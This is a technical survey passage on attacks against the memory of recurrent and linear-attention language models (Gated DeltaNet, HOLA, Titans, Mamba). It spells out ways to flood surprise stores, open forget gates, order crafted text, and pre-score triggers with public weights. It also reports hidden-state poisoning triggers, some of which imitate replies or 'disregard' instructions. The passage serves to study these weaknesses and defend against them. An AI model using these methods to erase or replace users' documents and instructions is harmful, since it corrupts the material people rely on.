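A further experiment showed that much of the failure on short texts came from how the models had learned to use their memory. Cabannes and colleagues gave each model 400 extra training steps, mostly on texts of this kind. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 92.8% for Gated DeltaNet and from 18.4% to 98.8% for Sparse Delta Memory. But at 32,000 tokens, the trained models scored only 1.6% and 29.6%, while full attention reached 87.4%. Training can make a memory much harder to flood with familiar kinds of text, but its limited size still reduces accuracy when the text is long. An attacker could also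 use a format that the extra training did not cover.

Cabannes and colleagues then tested the models before the extra training, changing only the type of key in a list of 200 pairs. Sparse Delta Memory retrieved 30% of the values when the keys were distinct letters, 19% for distinct words, 7% for numbers and 3% for UUIDs. They attribute the differences to similar keys landing on the same slots. This explanation fits Gated DeltaNet less well, because that model retrieved only 2% with letters and 8% with words. Full attention retrieved 90% to 99% with every key type.

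UUIDs were the most likely to interfere with one another here, but in the study of fine-tuning they did the least damage to facts about real names. Both results make sense if models give meaningless strings similar keys that lie far from the keys of ordinary names. If so, many random strings would mostly overwrite one another, and a list of plausible names would do more damage to the memory of a contract or a report.

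The heads also differ in how exposed they are to overwriting. On ordinary text, the sets of slots used by two tokens overlapped by about 24% on average (shared slots divided by all slots used by either token). One head had an overlap of about 3% and wrote to about 30,000 slots in a sequence of 8,000 tokens. Another had an overlap of 43% and wrote mostly to about 1,200 slots, updating them in place. Content in the second head would probably disappear sooner because later text keeps writing to the same slots.

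Choosing slots by content also protects some of the memory from a flood, because a write leaves unselected slots unchanged. In one head of a variant with 65,536 slots, a text of 8,192 tokens wrote to 65.8% of them. The same number of writes to randomly chosen slots would have reached almost all of them. To overwrite the remaining slots, an attacker would need text whose keys select them, and some may be hard to reach with any natural wording.

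The large memory in Sparse Delta Memory starts each sequence with contents learned during training, which the model uses as general knowledge. In a 1.4-billion-parameter version, these contents raised average accuracy on short tasks from 37.3% to 38.5%. Unlike an initially empty memory, this one could have some of its learned knowledge overwritten by crafted text, in addition to the user's material. A reset would restore the learned knowledge.

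### Update rules that limit interference

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule so that a write disturbs a stored pair only if both the keys and the values overlap. The new rule corrects a single number, vᵀMk, which measures how strongly the memory already associates the key k with the value v, rather than comparing the whole value with the memory's reading. The side effect on another pair is proportional to the product of the two overlaps. For example, if the keys overlap by 0.5 and the values by 0.2, the product is 0.1.

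The new rule makes it harder to erase a fact by contradicting it. Suppose a key holds the value (1, 0) and an attacker writes (0, 1) at the same key. With β = 1, the ordinary delta rule returns (0, 1). The new rule, which targets an association of 1, returns (1, 1), because the two values do not overlap and the second is added to the first. The old value survives, but the model must then select between the two. The same problem arises when the new value is a true correction.

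Among models with 1.5 billion parameters and no attention layers, the new model found a UUID in 8,000 tokens of natural text 20.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for Gated DeltaNet. It had no clear advantage in retrieving one of several pairs at the same length, scoring 23.4% against Gated DeltaNet's 24.0%. When the surrounding text repeated the same sentences many times, the new model found the hidden number only 29.4% of the time, while Gated DeltaNet scored 100%. Hartl and colleagues attribute the low score to leftovers that accumulate at recurring keys. An attacker might therefore do better against this rule by repeating a few sentences than by writing many different ones.

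Another change uses the value as an address. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Slot Attention-2*, combined the delta rule, which corrects the value for a key, with a second rule that corrects the key for a value. Used alone with β = 1, the second rule removes every stored association with the value it is writing. An attacker could then erase "the deadline is Friday" by attaching "Friday" to something unrelated, without knowing how the memory addresses the deadline. In the full model, the second rule works on an intermediate representation instead of the value, which should make this attack harder. The researchers did not test the model with hostile text.

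#### Keeping a record of earlier states

Oh and colleagues use three key-value pairs to explain why better gates alone cannot prevent forgetting. The keys are two-dimensional, with k₁ = k₂ + k₃. The correct answers are "no" for k₁ and "yes" for the other two. A linear memory's output for k₁ is always the sum of its outputs for k₂ and k₃, so if it answers "yes" for both k₂ and k₃, it must also answer "yes" for k₁. Additive writing gets two of the three answers wrong. The delta rule, with or without a forget gate, gets at least one wrong whatever settings it uses.

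The proposed remedy is a second memory that holds a slowly moving average of the first. A gate controls how much the model reads from each, and with suitable settings this recovers all three answers. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, adding the second memory to one delta-rule variant raised accuracy on a task with several pairs from 45.2% to 76.4% at about 1,000 tokens and from 23.8% to 39.8% at 4,000. A transformer scored 98.4% and 77.0% at those lengths.

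The average, which serves as the slow memory, could also preserve a fact after an attacker overwrites it in the fast memory. At the start of training, the average closes about 1/1,024 of the gap between the two memories at each token. At that rate, the slow memory would keep about 94% of its earlier contents after 64 tokens and 37% after 1,024. This protects the fact only if the user asks about it soon enough and the later gate reads from the slow memory. The model also computes the averaging rate from each token, so crafted text might speed up the replacement.

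#### Protecting facts with more support

An ordinary delta-rule memory stores no record of how often the text has confirmed a fact. A contradiction with a given write step changes a statement made ten times as easily as one made once, provided the memory returns the same value for both. Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, address this by storing an uncertainty for the memory's contents along with the contents themselves. For a key of length one, and when uncertainty is the same in every direction, the write step becomes

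β = p/(r + p)

where p is the uncertainty about what the memory holds and r is the model's estimate of how noisy the new token is. Each observation lowers p.

Suppose p starts at 1, r is always 1, and nothing drifts or decays. The first statement of a fact has a write step of 0.5. After nine consistent statements at the same key, p is 0.1, and a contradiction has a write step of 0.09. A fact stated only once is less protected, because a contradiction then has a write step of 0.33.

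An attacker whose text comes first can use the same protection, because nine copies of a false statement would reduce how much a later true one changes the memory. The model also computes r from the incoming token, so an attacker could look for text that produces a low r, which the model treats as reliable. If r fell to 0.1 in the example, the contradiction's write step would rise from 0.09 to 0.5. The token also affects how much the uncertainty grows over time, which gives the attacker another way to make a well-supported fact easier to overwrite.

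The practical versions store less information than the exact method. One keeps a separate uncertainty for each component of the key, so it can lose the information that a combination of components already has strong support. Bui and colleagues found that repeated or similar keys could then cause overly strong writes, a problem they reduced by scaling up the evidence from each observation. Their models predicted ordinary text better than other delta-rule models, but the researchers did not test whether the uncertainty protects against deliberate contradictions.

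### Why designers cannot simply remove collisions

Bui and colleagues show that forgetting alone is not enough to update a memory, using the example of a text that says someone lives in Paris and later that they have moved to Rome. Decay can weaken "Paris", but only a new write can store "Rome". To replace "Paris", the new write has to reach the address where the memory stored it.

If Sparse Delta Memory stored each version of a changing fact in a separate slot, a later question might retrieve several versions at once. Cabannes and colleagues therefore warn that training a model to avoid every collision may not improve its use of long texts. The model has to learn whether two similar keys refer to the same fact or to different ones, such as the liability limits in two contracts.

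Even a model that made this distinction perfectly would accept a false update to the right fact. The delta rule has no term for who wrote the text or whether that person had the authority to change the fact. Training could build some of this information into the write step by teaching the model to write less strongly when it reads an outside document, but genuine amendments can also arrive in outside documents.

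## Stores that keep only the most surprising tokens

The matrix memories described so far write every token, and surprise affects only the size of each write. Some newer models add a second memory that keeps exact copies of only the most surprising tokens. If crafted text is more surprising to the model than the user's own text, it can fill the entire second memory.

### How HOLA fills and reads its store

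HOLA, published in July 2026, adds such a store to every layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. Cui describes the following procedure:

1. The model computes a token's error and write step and updates the matrix as usual. The size of this write, β|e|, becomes the token's score. A token with an error of 1.2 and a write step of 0.5 scores 0.6.
2. Each layer's store has 64 places. Once they are full, a new token enters only if its score exceeds the lowest score in the store.
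3. The model then deletes the copy with the lowest score, whatever its age. A token's score never changes after the write.
4. To read, the model applies attention to the stored keys and values. A learned gate controls how much this reading adds to the matrix's own.

The reading also covers the current block of up to 256 tokens and one empty entry, which can absorb weight when nothing matches.

Storing exact copies helps little if the model averages them all together. With queries and keys of length one, a perfect match among 64 entries would receive only about 3.5% of the weight. HOLA lengthens both when it reads the stored copies, which raises the match's share to more than 99%. In a 46-million-parameter model, this change lowered perplexity from 70.1 to 59.5.

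Cui's largest model has 340 million parameters. The store reduced its perplexity from 27.32 to 22.92, while a store that kept the latest 64 tokens reduced it only to 25.04. The table shows how often these models found a hidden item, in tests with 100 examples each.

| Hidden item and surrounding text | Tokens | No store | Latest 64 tokens | 64 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in simple sentences | 8,000 | 83% | 74% | 98% |
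| Number in simple sentences | 32,000 | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Number in essays | 4,000 | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Number in essays | 8,000 | 9% | 4% | 35% |
| UUID in essays | 8,000 | 7% | 2% | 5% |

The simple sentences are stock phrases about things like the colour of grass (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025, *LoLA*), so a number stands out sharply. Essays contain names, figures and changes of subject that compete for the 64 places. This may explain part of the fall from 98% to 35% at 8,000 tokens, but the matrix alone also did much worse on essays.

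### Emptying the store

Cui tested only ordinary text, so the effect of a flood has to be calculated from the published rule. Suppose a store has w places and a genuine token has the r-th highest score so far. The model deletes its copy as soon as

w − r + 1

later tokens have higher scores. With 64 places, it takes 64 such tokens to remove the top-ranked copy, 45 to remove the one ranked 20th, and one to remove the one ranked last. Sixty-four tokens that outscore everything genuine empty the store, and they fit into about 50 English words. Any number of tokens with scores below the lowest in a full store have no effect on it.

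The next table shows what happens to a fact ranked 20th. The matrix column is calculated with 64-component keys, β = 1, no forget gate and random new keys, as in the earlier calculation of gradual loss.

| Later tokens | Left in the matrix | Store of latest 64 | Surprise store, higher-scoring tokens | Surprise store, lower-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
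| 32 | 60.4% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 64 | 36.5% | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| 256 | 1.8% | Lost | Lost | Kept |

Any text can push a fact out of a store that evicts by age, so an attacker needs no special wording. But the store recovers quickly, because the next 64 genuine tokens replace the crafted ones. In HOLA, the lowest score in a full store can only rise, so crafted tokens with very high scores would stay until the context ended and shut out most of the genuine text that followed.

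An attacker may not need to empty the store to spoil an answer. If a number spans seven tokens and the lowest-ranked is 60th, five higher-scoring tokens push that digit out of the store.

An attacker's main difficulty is getting crafted tokens to score high enough to be stored. In a 32,000-token context, the 64 stored tokens are the top 0.2%, so crafted tokens must outscore nearly all the others. Each of the model's 24 layers also computes its own scores. If only one crafted token in ten outscored the genuine ones in a given layer, filling that layer's store would take 640 crafted tokens. Hugging Face's *HOLA 340M* page offers the trained model for download, so an attacker could compute the scores of candidate text before publishing it.

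### What limits the damage

A fact may survive in the matrix even if the store no longer holds its exact copy. The model without a store still found the number in simple sentences 83% of the time at 8,000 tokens, but only 14% at 32,000. However, a token's score is the size of its write to the matrix, so the tokens that take over the store also change the matrix the most, and both memories could fail together.

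A store full of useless tokens may be worse than no store. In Cui's comparison of scoring rules, the model recalled far less with a store of the tokens with the largest errors than with no store. Keeping the tokens that had received the most attention also lowered accuracy, from 55% to 43%. These models used the weaker form of reading, so the sharper form might reduce the harm.

The store has some protection against repeated tokens because their surprise scores fall as the matrix learns the key. An attacker can keep the errors large by alternating two contradictory values for the same key. This does little to replace a fact in the matrix, but it helps keep the attacker's tokens in the store.

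HOLA also measures the error after the forget gate has acted. If the matrix returns the correct value v before the gate acts, the error afterward is αv, where α is the fraction erased. A familiar token that triggers 90% forgetting would therefore have an error nine-tenths the length of its value, and could score highly despite adding nothing new.

Reading still depends on how well each stored key matches the query. A key's weight is roughly proportional to exp(11c), where c is its overlap with the query. Ignoring the current block and the empty entry, a key with an overlap of 0.8 gets about 99% of the weight if the other 63 keys have zero overlap. A genuine copy of a fact therefore remains readable if it survives a flood of unrelated tokens. If the genuine copy is gone, a crafted token on the same subject would get most of the weight instead. An attacker could use most of a passage to displace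 the fact and a few tokens to supply a false one.

### Re-scoring and exact copies in other designs

An earlier model, B'MOJO, also stores tokens that its recurrent memory predicts badly. *B'MOJO* (Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm in which a token enters the store if its error exceeds the lowest error already there. The algorithm removes nothing in exchange, so the store can grow until it reaches hardware limits. A flood of high-error tokens would first increase the model's memory use, and would displace genuine tokens only once an operator capped the store. The algorithm scores tokens by error alone, with no learned write step to discount useless surprises.

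The B'MOJO store contributed less than HOLA's. In a 790-million-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 22.6% to 23.4% on a test of extracting facts from web pages and lowered accuracy on two sets of questions about long documents. An attacker who emptied it would have done little harm to the model's accuracy on these tests.

LoLA, the model by McDermott and colleagues, scores each stored pair by how badly the matrix currently returns the pair's value, and recalculates every score as the matrix changes. A crafted pair can therefore lose its place if the matrix starts returning its value correctly, whereas in HOLA it would keep its original score. LoLA keeps stored pairs out of the matrix until they are displaced, then writes them into it. A displaced fact becomes harder to read because it mixes with other entries, but it does not disappear at once.

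In a test of recalling numbers hidden in simple sentences, with 4,000-token inputs, LoLA raised accuracy from 0.6% to 97.4% using a cache 4.6 times smaller than a comparable transformer's. Without the exact copies in that cache, its matrix recalled almost none of the numbers, so a fact pushed out of the cache might be lost even if it is written into the matrix.

Re-scoring can create a different weakness if later text affects the score. *Back from the Future* (Gould and van den Hengel, 2026) describes a method for ordinary transformers that keeps the keys and values of the tokens hardest to predict from the text after them. With room for 512 tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model using this method solved 75.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 65.4% when it kept only the latest tokens and 81.4% with no limit.

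Under this rule, an attacker could restate a user's contract clause almost word for word. The original wording would become easy to predict, so the model might delete it and keep the attacker's version. If the attacker changed a figure, the original figure might survive, because the later text would not predict it. Gould and van den Hengel did not test such text. On tasks with long inputs, they permanently reserved places for the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. This would protect the prompt from displacement, but not the user's documents.

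### Quotas and random selection

Reserving places for different parts of the input limits how much one passage can displace. In *DeltaS*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of quota on video, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that combines Gated DeltaNet layers with full attention. They score each second of video by how much it changes the DeltaNet layers' matrices, relative to their size beforehand, and use the scores to choose which tokens to keep for attention.

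Scores tended to be higher near the start of a video, so a single ranking kept too much early footage. Kwon and colleagues therefore divide the older footage into four equal periods and give each the same number of places. The model has places for 8,192 tokens and always keeps the first four and the latest 1,024, which leaves 1,791 places for each period. One second of video takes about 125 tokens.

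By this arithmetic, a minute of crafted footage could fill every place if there were no quotas. With quotas, roughly 15 seconds could fill one period's share, and the other three periods would keep their footage. But the periods lengthen with the video. In an hour-long recording, each covers about 15 minutes, so 15 seconds of crafted footage could displace everything the model had kept from one of them.

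Kwon and colleagues also tried HOLA's score with the same quotas, using only ordinary videos. On the longest of three sets of videos, the model answered 44.9% of questions correctly with HOLA's score, 46.0% with their own, and 37.9% when it kept tokens at even intervals. Their score measures the net change over a second of video, so contradictory writes that cancel within that second would add little to it.

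Other video systems differ in how much they rely on surprise to decide what to keep. *Cambrian-S* (2025) drops or merges the least surprising frames when its memory is full. *Dreamcatcher* (2026) first reserves part of its budget for a range of visual details in every block, then uses the rest for details that its predictor got wrong. A flood of surprising input should be able to fill only the second part. Evicting the oldest frames first would keep attackers from manipulating the scores, but when *Surprise Forcing* (2026) tried this in a video generator, colours and the structure of foliage drifted as useful older frames disappeared.

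*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar choice in training language models on a series of tasks. Its system stores examples to practise on later, choosing those the model predicts worst and giving each task an equal quota. This did better than random selection in the paper's tests, although the paper cites two earlier studies in which random selection did better. It also describes a method that rejects examples the model still predicts badly after an update. Such a check might remove gibberish from a memory, but a fluent false statement could pass.

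A store that kept tokens at random would be very hard to flood. If it kept 64 tokens from a 32,000-token context containing 64 crafted ones, it would keep about 0.13 crafted tokens on average, but the user's fact would have only a 0.2% chance of being kept. A compromise is to make retention more likely as the score rises, without guaranteeing it. *Forget Without Compromise* (2026) proposes sampling instead of always keeping the highest scores, partly because scores are noisy and evictions are permanent. It reports better retrieval than methods with a strict ranking. Sampling would make the loss in the displacement calculation gradual instead of sudden, but crafted text with very high scores would still have an advantage.

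### Selective retention in agents' text memories

Tests on agents that keep written records of past tasks give evidence of what an attacker could gain by controlling which records are kept. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave language models sets of past experiences from which to form lasting memories. To test what they call selection poisoning, they kept the same pool of genuine experiences and the same number retained, and changed only which ones were retained.

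The harmful selection made six models switch to the attacker's preferred behaviour on 52.4% to 84.3% of multiple-choice questions and 66.0% to 91.3% of free-form ones. These rates cover only questions that a model answered as intended both without any memory and with a properly selected memory. Using the full pool instead of the harmful selection raised the share of intended answers from 47.6% to 93.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 28.8% to 96.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

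These results show that removing true information from a model's memory can change its decisions, even when nothing false is added. Screening offered little protection. The best of five defences that Pan and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash reduced the success rate of selection poisoning only from 68.9% to 63.6%. The experiments don't measure how easily an attacker could manipulate a surprise score, because these memories hold text rather than weights and the researchers chose the harmful selections directly.

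## Forget gates that an input can open

An attacker can also erase a memory without forcing a large write, by finding text that opens the forget gate. In Titans (Behrouz et al.), the gate's value α can come close to 1, and a single token that pushes it there clears nearly all of the memory.

The model computes α from the current token alone, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what the memory already holds, as they would for a forced write. In a first layer that receives the text directly, a token produces the same α whatever the user has loaded. In later layers, the token's representation also reflects earlier text, so α is harder to predict. Even so, someone with the weights could test how candidate passages affect the gates after a few hundred different documents and keep one that works after most of them.

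### Half-lives

If α stays constant, the fraction of a stored item left after n tokens is (1 − α)ⁿ, and the half-life is ln ½ / ln(1 − α).

| α | Half-life in tokens | Left after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1 | practically nothing |

The retained fractions multiply, so one token with α = 0.9 erases as much as 229 tokens with α = 0.01. An attacker can avoid such a conspicuous token by spreading the erasure over a passage. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 across 100 tokens leaves 0.6% of the earlier contents instead of 37%. Gates of 0.05 are unremarkable, since Waide and Lieck measured values around that level, and others near 0.3, in agents that did their task well.

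Trained gates open almost fully on ordinary text; Lufkin and colleagues observed such near-resets in Gated DeltaNet. An attacker therefore only has to find text that triggers this normal behavior at the wrong moment.

Designs differ in how much one gate controls. *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark of many architectures, lists their settings. Gated DeltaNet has one gate per head, which shrinks the head's whole matrix. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate gate for each channel, so a crafted token would have to open many gates to clear a head. MoM sends each token to two of four memories plus a shared one, so a single token should not be able to change the other two.

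### The order of the text

Decay removes an attacker's write as readily as the user's content. A forget gate can erase only what is already in the memory, so which one is lost depends on which the model reads first.

Suppose ordinary tokens have α = 0.01, and the attacker has ten tokens with α = 0.3 and a false statement to plant. The user's fact and the false statement have orthogonal keys, so neither overwrites the other. 100 ordinary tokens then follow before the question.

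| Order of the text | User's fact left | False statement left |
|---|---|---|
| Fact, gate-opening tokens, false statement | 1% | 37% |
| Fact, false statement, gate-opening tokens | 1% | 1% |
| Gate-opening tokens, false statement, fact | 37% | 36% |

In the first order, the attacker clears the memory and then writes to it. In the second, the attacker erases their own statement along with the fact, which still works if they only want the model to forget. In the third, the crafted text comes before anything worth erasing, so the gate does no harm.

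The standing instructions at the top of a context are therefore the most exposed, since every later document could erase them. An operator could have the model read untrusted documents first and the important material last, or repeat that material after each document. Forgetting would then help the user, because if the gate opens when the subject changes at the end of a web page, it also clears whatever the page added to memory. But an attack could still erase a legitimate document that arrived before it, and in a long session with many tool calls there may be no safe order.

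It also matters whether a model applies the gate before or after it measures the error. Gated DeltaNet, as described in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), shrinks the memory first and then measures the error against what is left. Titans measures the error against the memory before shrinking it. Suppose the memory returns 1 for a key, and a token with α = 0.9 and a write step of 0.5 repeats the value 1 at the same key. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the reading to 0.1, measures an error of 0.9 and raises the reading to 0.55. Titans measures no error, so its reading shrinks to 0.1 and stays there. Both models lose nine-tenths of everything stored under keys orthogonal to that one.

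A token that both contradicts a stored value and opens the forget gate changes the memory more in Titans than in Gated DeltaNet. If the token carries the value −1 instead, Gated DeltaNet ends at −0.45, while Titans ends at −0.9 because it corrects for an old value that the gate has already removed. With a write step of 1, Titans would overshoot to −1.9.

### Why designers keep the gate

A designer could remove the exposure by removing the gate, but several comparisons have measured a resulting loss of recall. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced Gated DeltaNet, compares models on tests that hide one fact in a long text. When the surrounding text was repetitive and there was little else to store, decay hurt recall, and Mamba-2, which forgets but has no delta rule, got much worse beyond about 2,000 tokens. When the surrounding text was real essays, DeltaNet's accuracy dropped sharply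 as the texts got longer, because it has no gate to clear out irrelevant material and its stored entries interfered with one another. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which have gates, held up better.

Models still need a way to forget after full-attention layers are added. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the share of these layers in hybrid models. Designs without gated or delta-style forgetting did not reach a Transformer's recall at any share.

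A less drastic option is to limit how far the gate can open. HGRN and HGRN2, two of the models in *Tasklets*, set a lower bound on the fraction of its contents that each layer keeps. If a layer had to keep at least 95% at every token, ten crafted tokens would leave at least 60% of its contents. Without the bound, ten tokens with α = 0.3 would leave 3%. A hundred crafted tokens could still reduce the contents to 0.6% under the bound, so it helps against short phrases but does little against long documents. It also makes the model slower to clear material it no longer needs.

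Behrouz and colleagues mention another variant, which they did not use in their experiments, where the model computes one value of α for a whole chunk to speed up training. This might dilute the effect of a single crafted token, but it would not hinder an attacker who can fill the chunk. For example, if one token in a chunk of 16 has α = 0.9 and the others have 0.01, applying the gates token by token leaves 8.6% of the memory. Using their average at each of the 16 steps would leave 34%.

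### How a short phrase can overwrite Mamba's state

The only measured attacks aimed at this kind of forgetting are Le Mercier and colleagues' hidden state poisoning attacks on Mamba. Mamba's memory, the hidden state, is a set of numbers that start at zero and change with each token. The model computes a positive step size, Δ, from each token, and a component of the state with decay rate c keeps the fraction e^(−cΔ) of its value. If c = 1, the component keeps 99% of its value when Δ = 0.01 (α = 0.01) and 13.5% when Δ = 2 (α = 0.865).

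The step also controls how much a token writes. In Mamba's published equations, a token that erases a fraction α of a component adds new input in proportion to α, so a token that erases a large fraction also writes strongly. Titans computes α and θ separately, so a token can erase without writing.

Le Mercier and colleagues use a contraction argument to show that a short sequence, the trigger, can overwrite the state. Each token in the trigger shrinks the old state by at least a factor ρ, which is less than 1. After L tokens, at most ρᴸ of the old state's length remains. The last token adds new input of length m. This new input outweighs everything left from before the trigger once

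L > ln(|h|/m) / (−ln ρ)

where |h| is the length of the state when the trigger begins. If the state is ten times as long as the new input, four tokens are enough with ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.9 it takes 22, and with ρ = 0.99 it takes 230.

The argument is sound, but it does not show that a trained model has tokens with a small ρ, which are the dangerous ones. Every token shrinks the state a little, so the inequality also holds for ordinary text that is long enough. The factor ρ also has to bound the component that shrinks least, so one slow component can keep it close to 1 while the others vanish. Even when the new input outweighs the old state, later layers may still pick out the old state's weak signal.

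A first experiment searched for such tokens by building six-token triggers, trying 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 at each position and keeping the best. It compared the first layer's state after an abstract plus the trigger with its state after the trigger alone. If the two states point in the same direction, the abstract has left almost no trace. Over 100 runs, the states aligned roughly exponentially from the second token on, as expected from the contraction argument, and the best trigger reached a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means identical directions). The triggers were meaningless strings, which a gibberish filter might catch, and the experiment covered only the first of Mamba's 64 layers.

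### The benchmark

To check whether the model really loses information, Le Mercier and colleagues built a test from 120 abstracts of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The papers were too recent to have been in the models' training data. Each abstract has one question with the answer "true" and one with the answer "false". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and with a second model.

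Each prompt contains the target abstract, the trigger, up to six other abstracts and the questions, in that order. This matches the damaging order in the calculation above, where the attack comes after the user's content and before unrelated text. The main results use six other abstracts, which brings the prompt to about 1,800 tokens, close to the 2,048 the smaller models were built for.

Guessing gets half the answers right, so the score corrects for chance:

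score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5)

An accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5, and anything at or below 50% gives 0.

The seven main triggers are short natural-language phrases, which the researchers wrote without using the models' weights. Some are instructions to disregard what came before, and others imitate a reply or a system notice. The researchers first targeted Mamba-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters and no attention layers, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Neither model was tuned to follow instructions.

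### Results for Mamba

Mamba scored 0.242 without a trigger. The seven triggers lowered its score by 62% on average, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them. The Transformers showed no comparable drop. Pythia's score rose under some triggers and fell under others, and three tuned Transformers with 3 to 70 billion parameters kept their accuracy.

The 62% fall in Mamba's score sounds larger than it is. The original score of 0.242 means that Mamba answered about 149 of 240 questions correctly, where guessing would get 120. With the triggers, it answered about 131 correctly. The triggers therefore removed most of its small advantage over guessing, about 18 of 29 answers.

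Pythia is a weak control for the same reason. Its clean score was only 0.033, so it could hardly fall further. The tuned Transformers are better evidence that attention protects the information, but they differ from Mamba in training and ability as well as in architecture. A fair comparison would need a pure Mamba model tuned to follow instructions and about as capable as those Transformers, and none was available.

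A scoring error once made one of the seven triggers appear to reduce Mamba's score to zero. The program located the model's answer by counting the characters in the prompt, and with certain punctuation the count was off by one, so "True" became "rue" and was marked wrong. Correct decoding gave an accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 61.5% without a trigger. An earlier version of the paper, which included the false zero, put the average fall at 71%.

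The prompt could also include a warning at the start to disregard any instruction to forget, or a reminder naming the target abstract before the questions. The table gives Mamba's scores for each combination, excluding the trigger that the program had misread.

| Added instructions | No trigger | Average of six triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.075 |
| Warning at the start | 0.192 | 0.118 |
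| Reminder before the questions | 0.275 | 0.147 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.108 |

The warning lowered the clean score, which the researchers attribute to the longer prompt, but it helped somewhat when a trigger was present. The reminder helped both with and without a trigger. It contained no facts from the abstract beyond the title, so it could not have helped the model recover anything if the triggers had wiped the state completely. Some of the content therefore seems to have survived, and the researchers' description of the overwriting as "irreversible" is probably too strong for these phrases.

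#### Forgetting or obeying

A second set of tests makes it unlikely that Mamba lost accuracy only because it obeyed an instruction to forget. In these tests, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, repeatedly proposed a trigger, saw its score, guessed what made it work and proposed another. It tried 146 triggers on Mamba. The researchers discarded 38 of them because of the scoring fault, since a search that optimizes a score will find errors in the scoring as well as weaknesses in the model.

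The strongest of the remaining triggers imitated a reply saying that the earlier text was gone, and it lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A version with the opposite meaning, saying that the text was safe and would be kept, still lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. Neutral sentences about a lighthouse and an orchestra lowered it by about one point or less. The form of the phrase evidently caused most of the drop, and its meaning added a little.

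These differences are close to the measurement noise. With 240 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 3 points. One trigger scored 0.217 in the main test and 0.125 in the search, although both used the reminder. The ranking of individual phrases is therefore less reliable than the general pattern that imitated replies do harm and neutral sentences mostly do not.

### Mixed results for Mamba-2

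The contraction argument also applies to Mamba-2, which replaces the separate decay rates within a head with a single one. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that a token that opens a head's gate therefore wipes the whole head at once, but that the attacker has to find tokens that open the gates of many heads together. Gated DeltaNet also uses a single decay rate per head.

The seven original triggers showed no clear effect on Mamba-2. Its clean score was only 0.117, even with the reminder. Four triggers lowered it to between 0.058 and 0.108, and three raised it, one to 0.267.

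The search with Gemini did find stronger triggers. Of the 95 phrases tested, 37 brought the score to 0, and all of these imitated the start of a reply. One of the most effective lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 45.8%. Small changes in format had large effects. A remark about the weather, laid out as a reply, reduced the score to 0.017, but the same remark with a different label in front of it scored 0.167, above the clean result.

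It is unclear how much of this is forgetting. Each abstract has one true and one false statement, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets half right and scores 0. An imitated reply could make the model repeat one answer while its state still held the abstract's content. The best of 95 attempts was also scored on the same questions that guided the search, so it will look stronger than it would on new ones.

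### Hybrids with attention layers

A hybrid's attention layers can access text that its recurrent layers have lost. Le Mercier and colleagues tested two large instruction-tuned hybrids. Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters, and seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba layers. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers.

| Model | Clean score | Scores under the seven triggers |
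|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, with reminder | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

The triggers had no effect on Jamba. Nemotron did at least as well as before under six of them and worse under one. The questions were easy for both models, so the test would miss moderate damage that attention could compensate for.

Jamba did collapse under a trigger that contained a special token, a reserved marker that separates documents in training data. The researchers had searched for stronger triggers with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, then recombines and alters them. This method needs full access to the model. The marker also made Pythia collapse, and Pythia is a Transformer with no recurrent state to poison, so the forget gate alone cannot explain the collapse. Nemotron was unaffected, with a score of 0.958.

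The scoring fault also casts some doubt on this result. The faulty program removed such markers from the decoded text but still counted their characters, which would have cut off the beginning of the answer. The paper's appendix lists Mamba's score of zero under this trigger among the results that should not count as successful attacks. If the tests of Jamba and Pythia used the same program, their collapse may also be partly or wholly an error. In any case, a marker that one model reserves can be ordinary text to another, and an operator can strip reserved markers from outside documents before the model reads them.

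Le Mercier and colleagues also studied how such phrases affect prompt injection.

### Activations in the middle layers

To look for traces of the attack inside Mamba, the researchers then measured the length of each layer's output vector at the token right after the trigger and compared it with the benchmark score. In layers 28 to 37, longer outputs went with lower scores, and the correlation was strongest in layer 29, at −0.97. They propose that a trigger saturates the state in the first layer and that the disturbance then grows in the middle layers, where other studies have located much of Mamba's factual recall.

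The correlation was calculated from eight points, one of which is the trigger wrongly scored as zero. That trigger produced the longest output in layer 29, 12.06 compared with 9.49 without a trigger, but barely lowered accuracy once the answers were decoded correctly. The correlation is −0.94 across the other seven points, but much weaker when this trigger is included with its corrected score. Output length may therefore show that a phrase is unusual without showing whether it did any harm.

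In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) developed the idea into a detector that uses many measurements of Mamba's layer outputs. It identified résumés containing triggers with an F1 score of 99.3% when trained on the same triggers and 82.2% on the least familiar group. They did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

### From Mamba to error-driven memories

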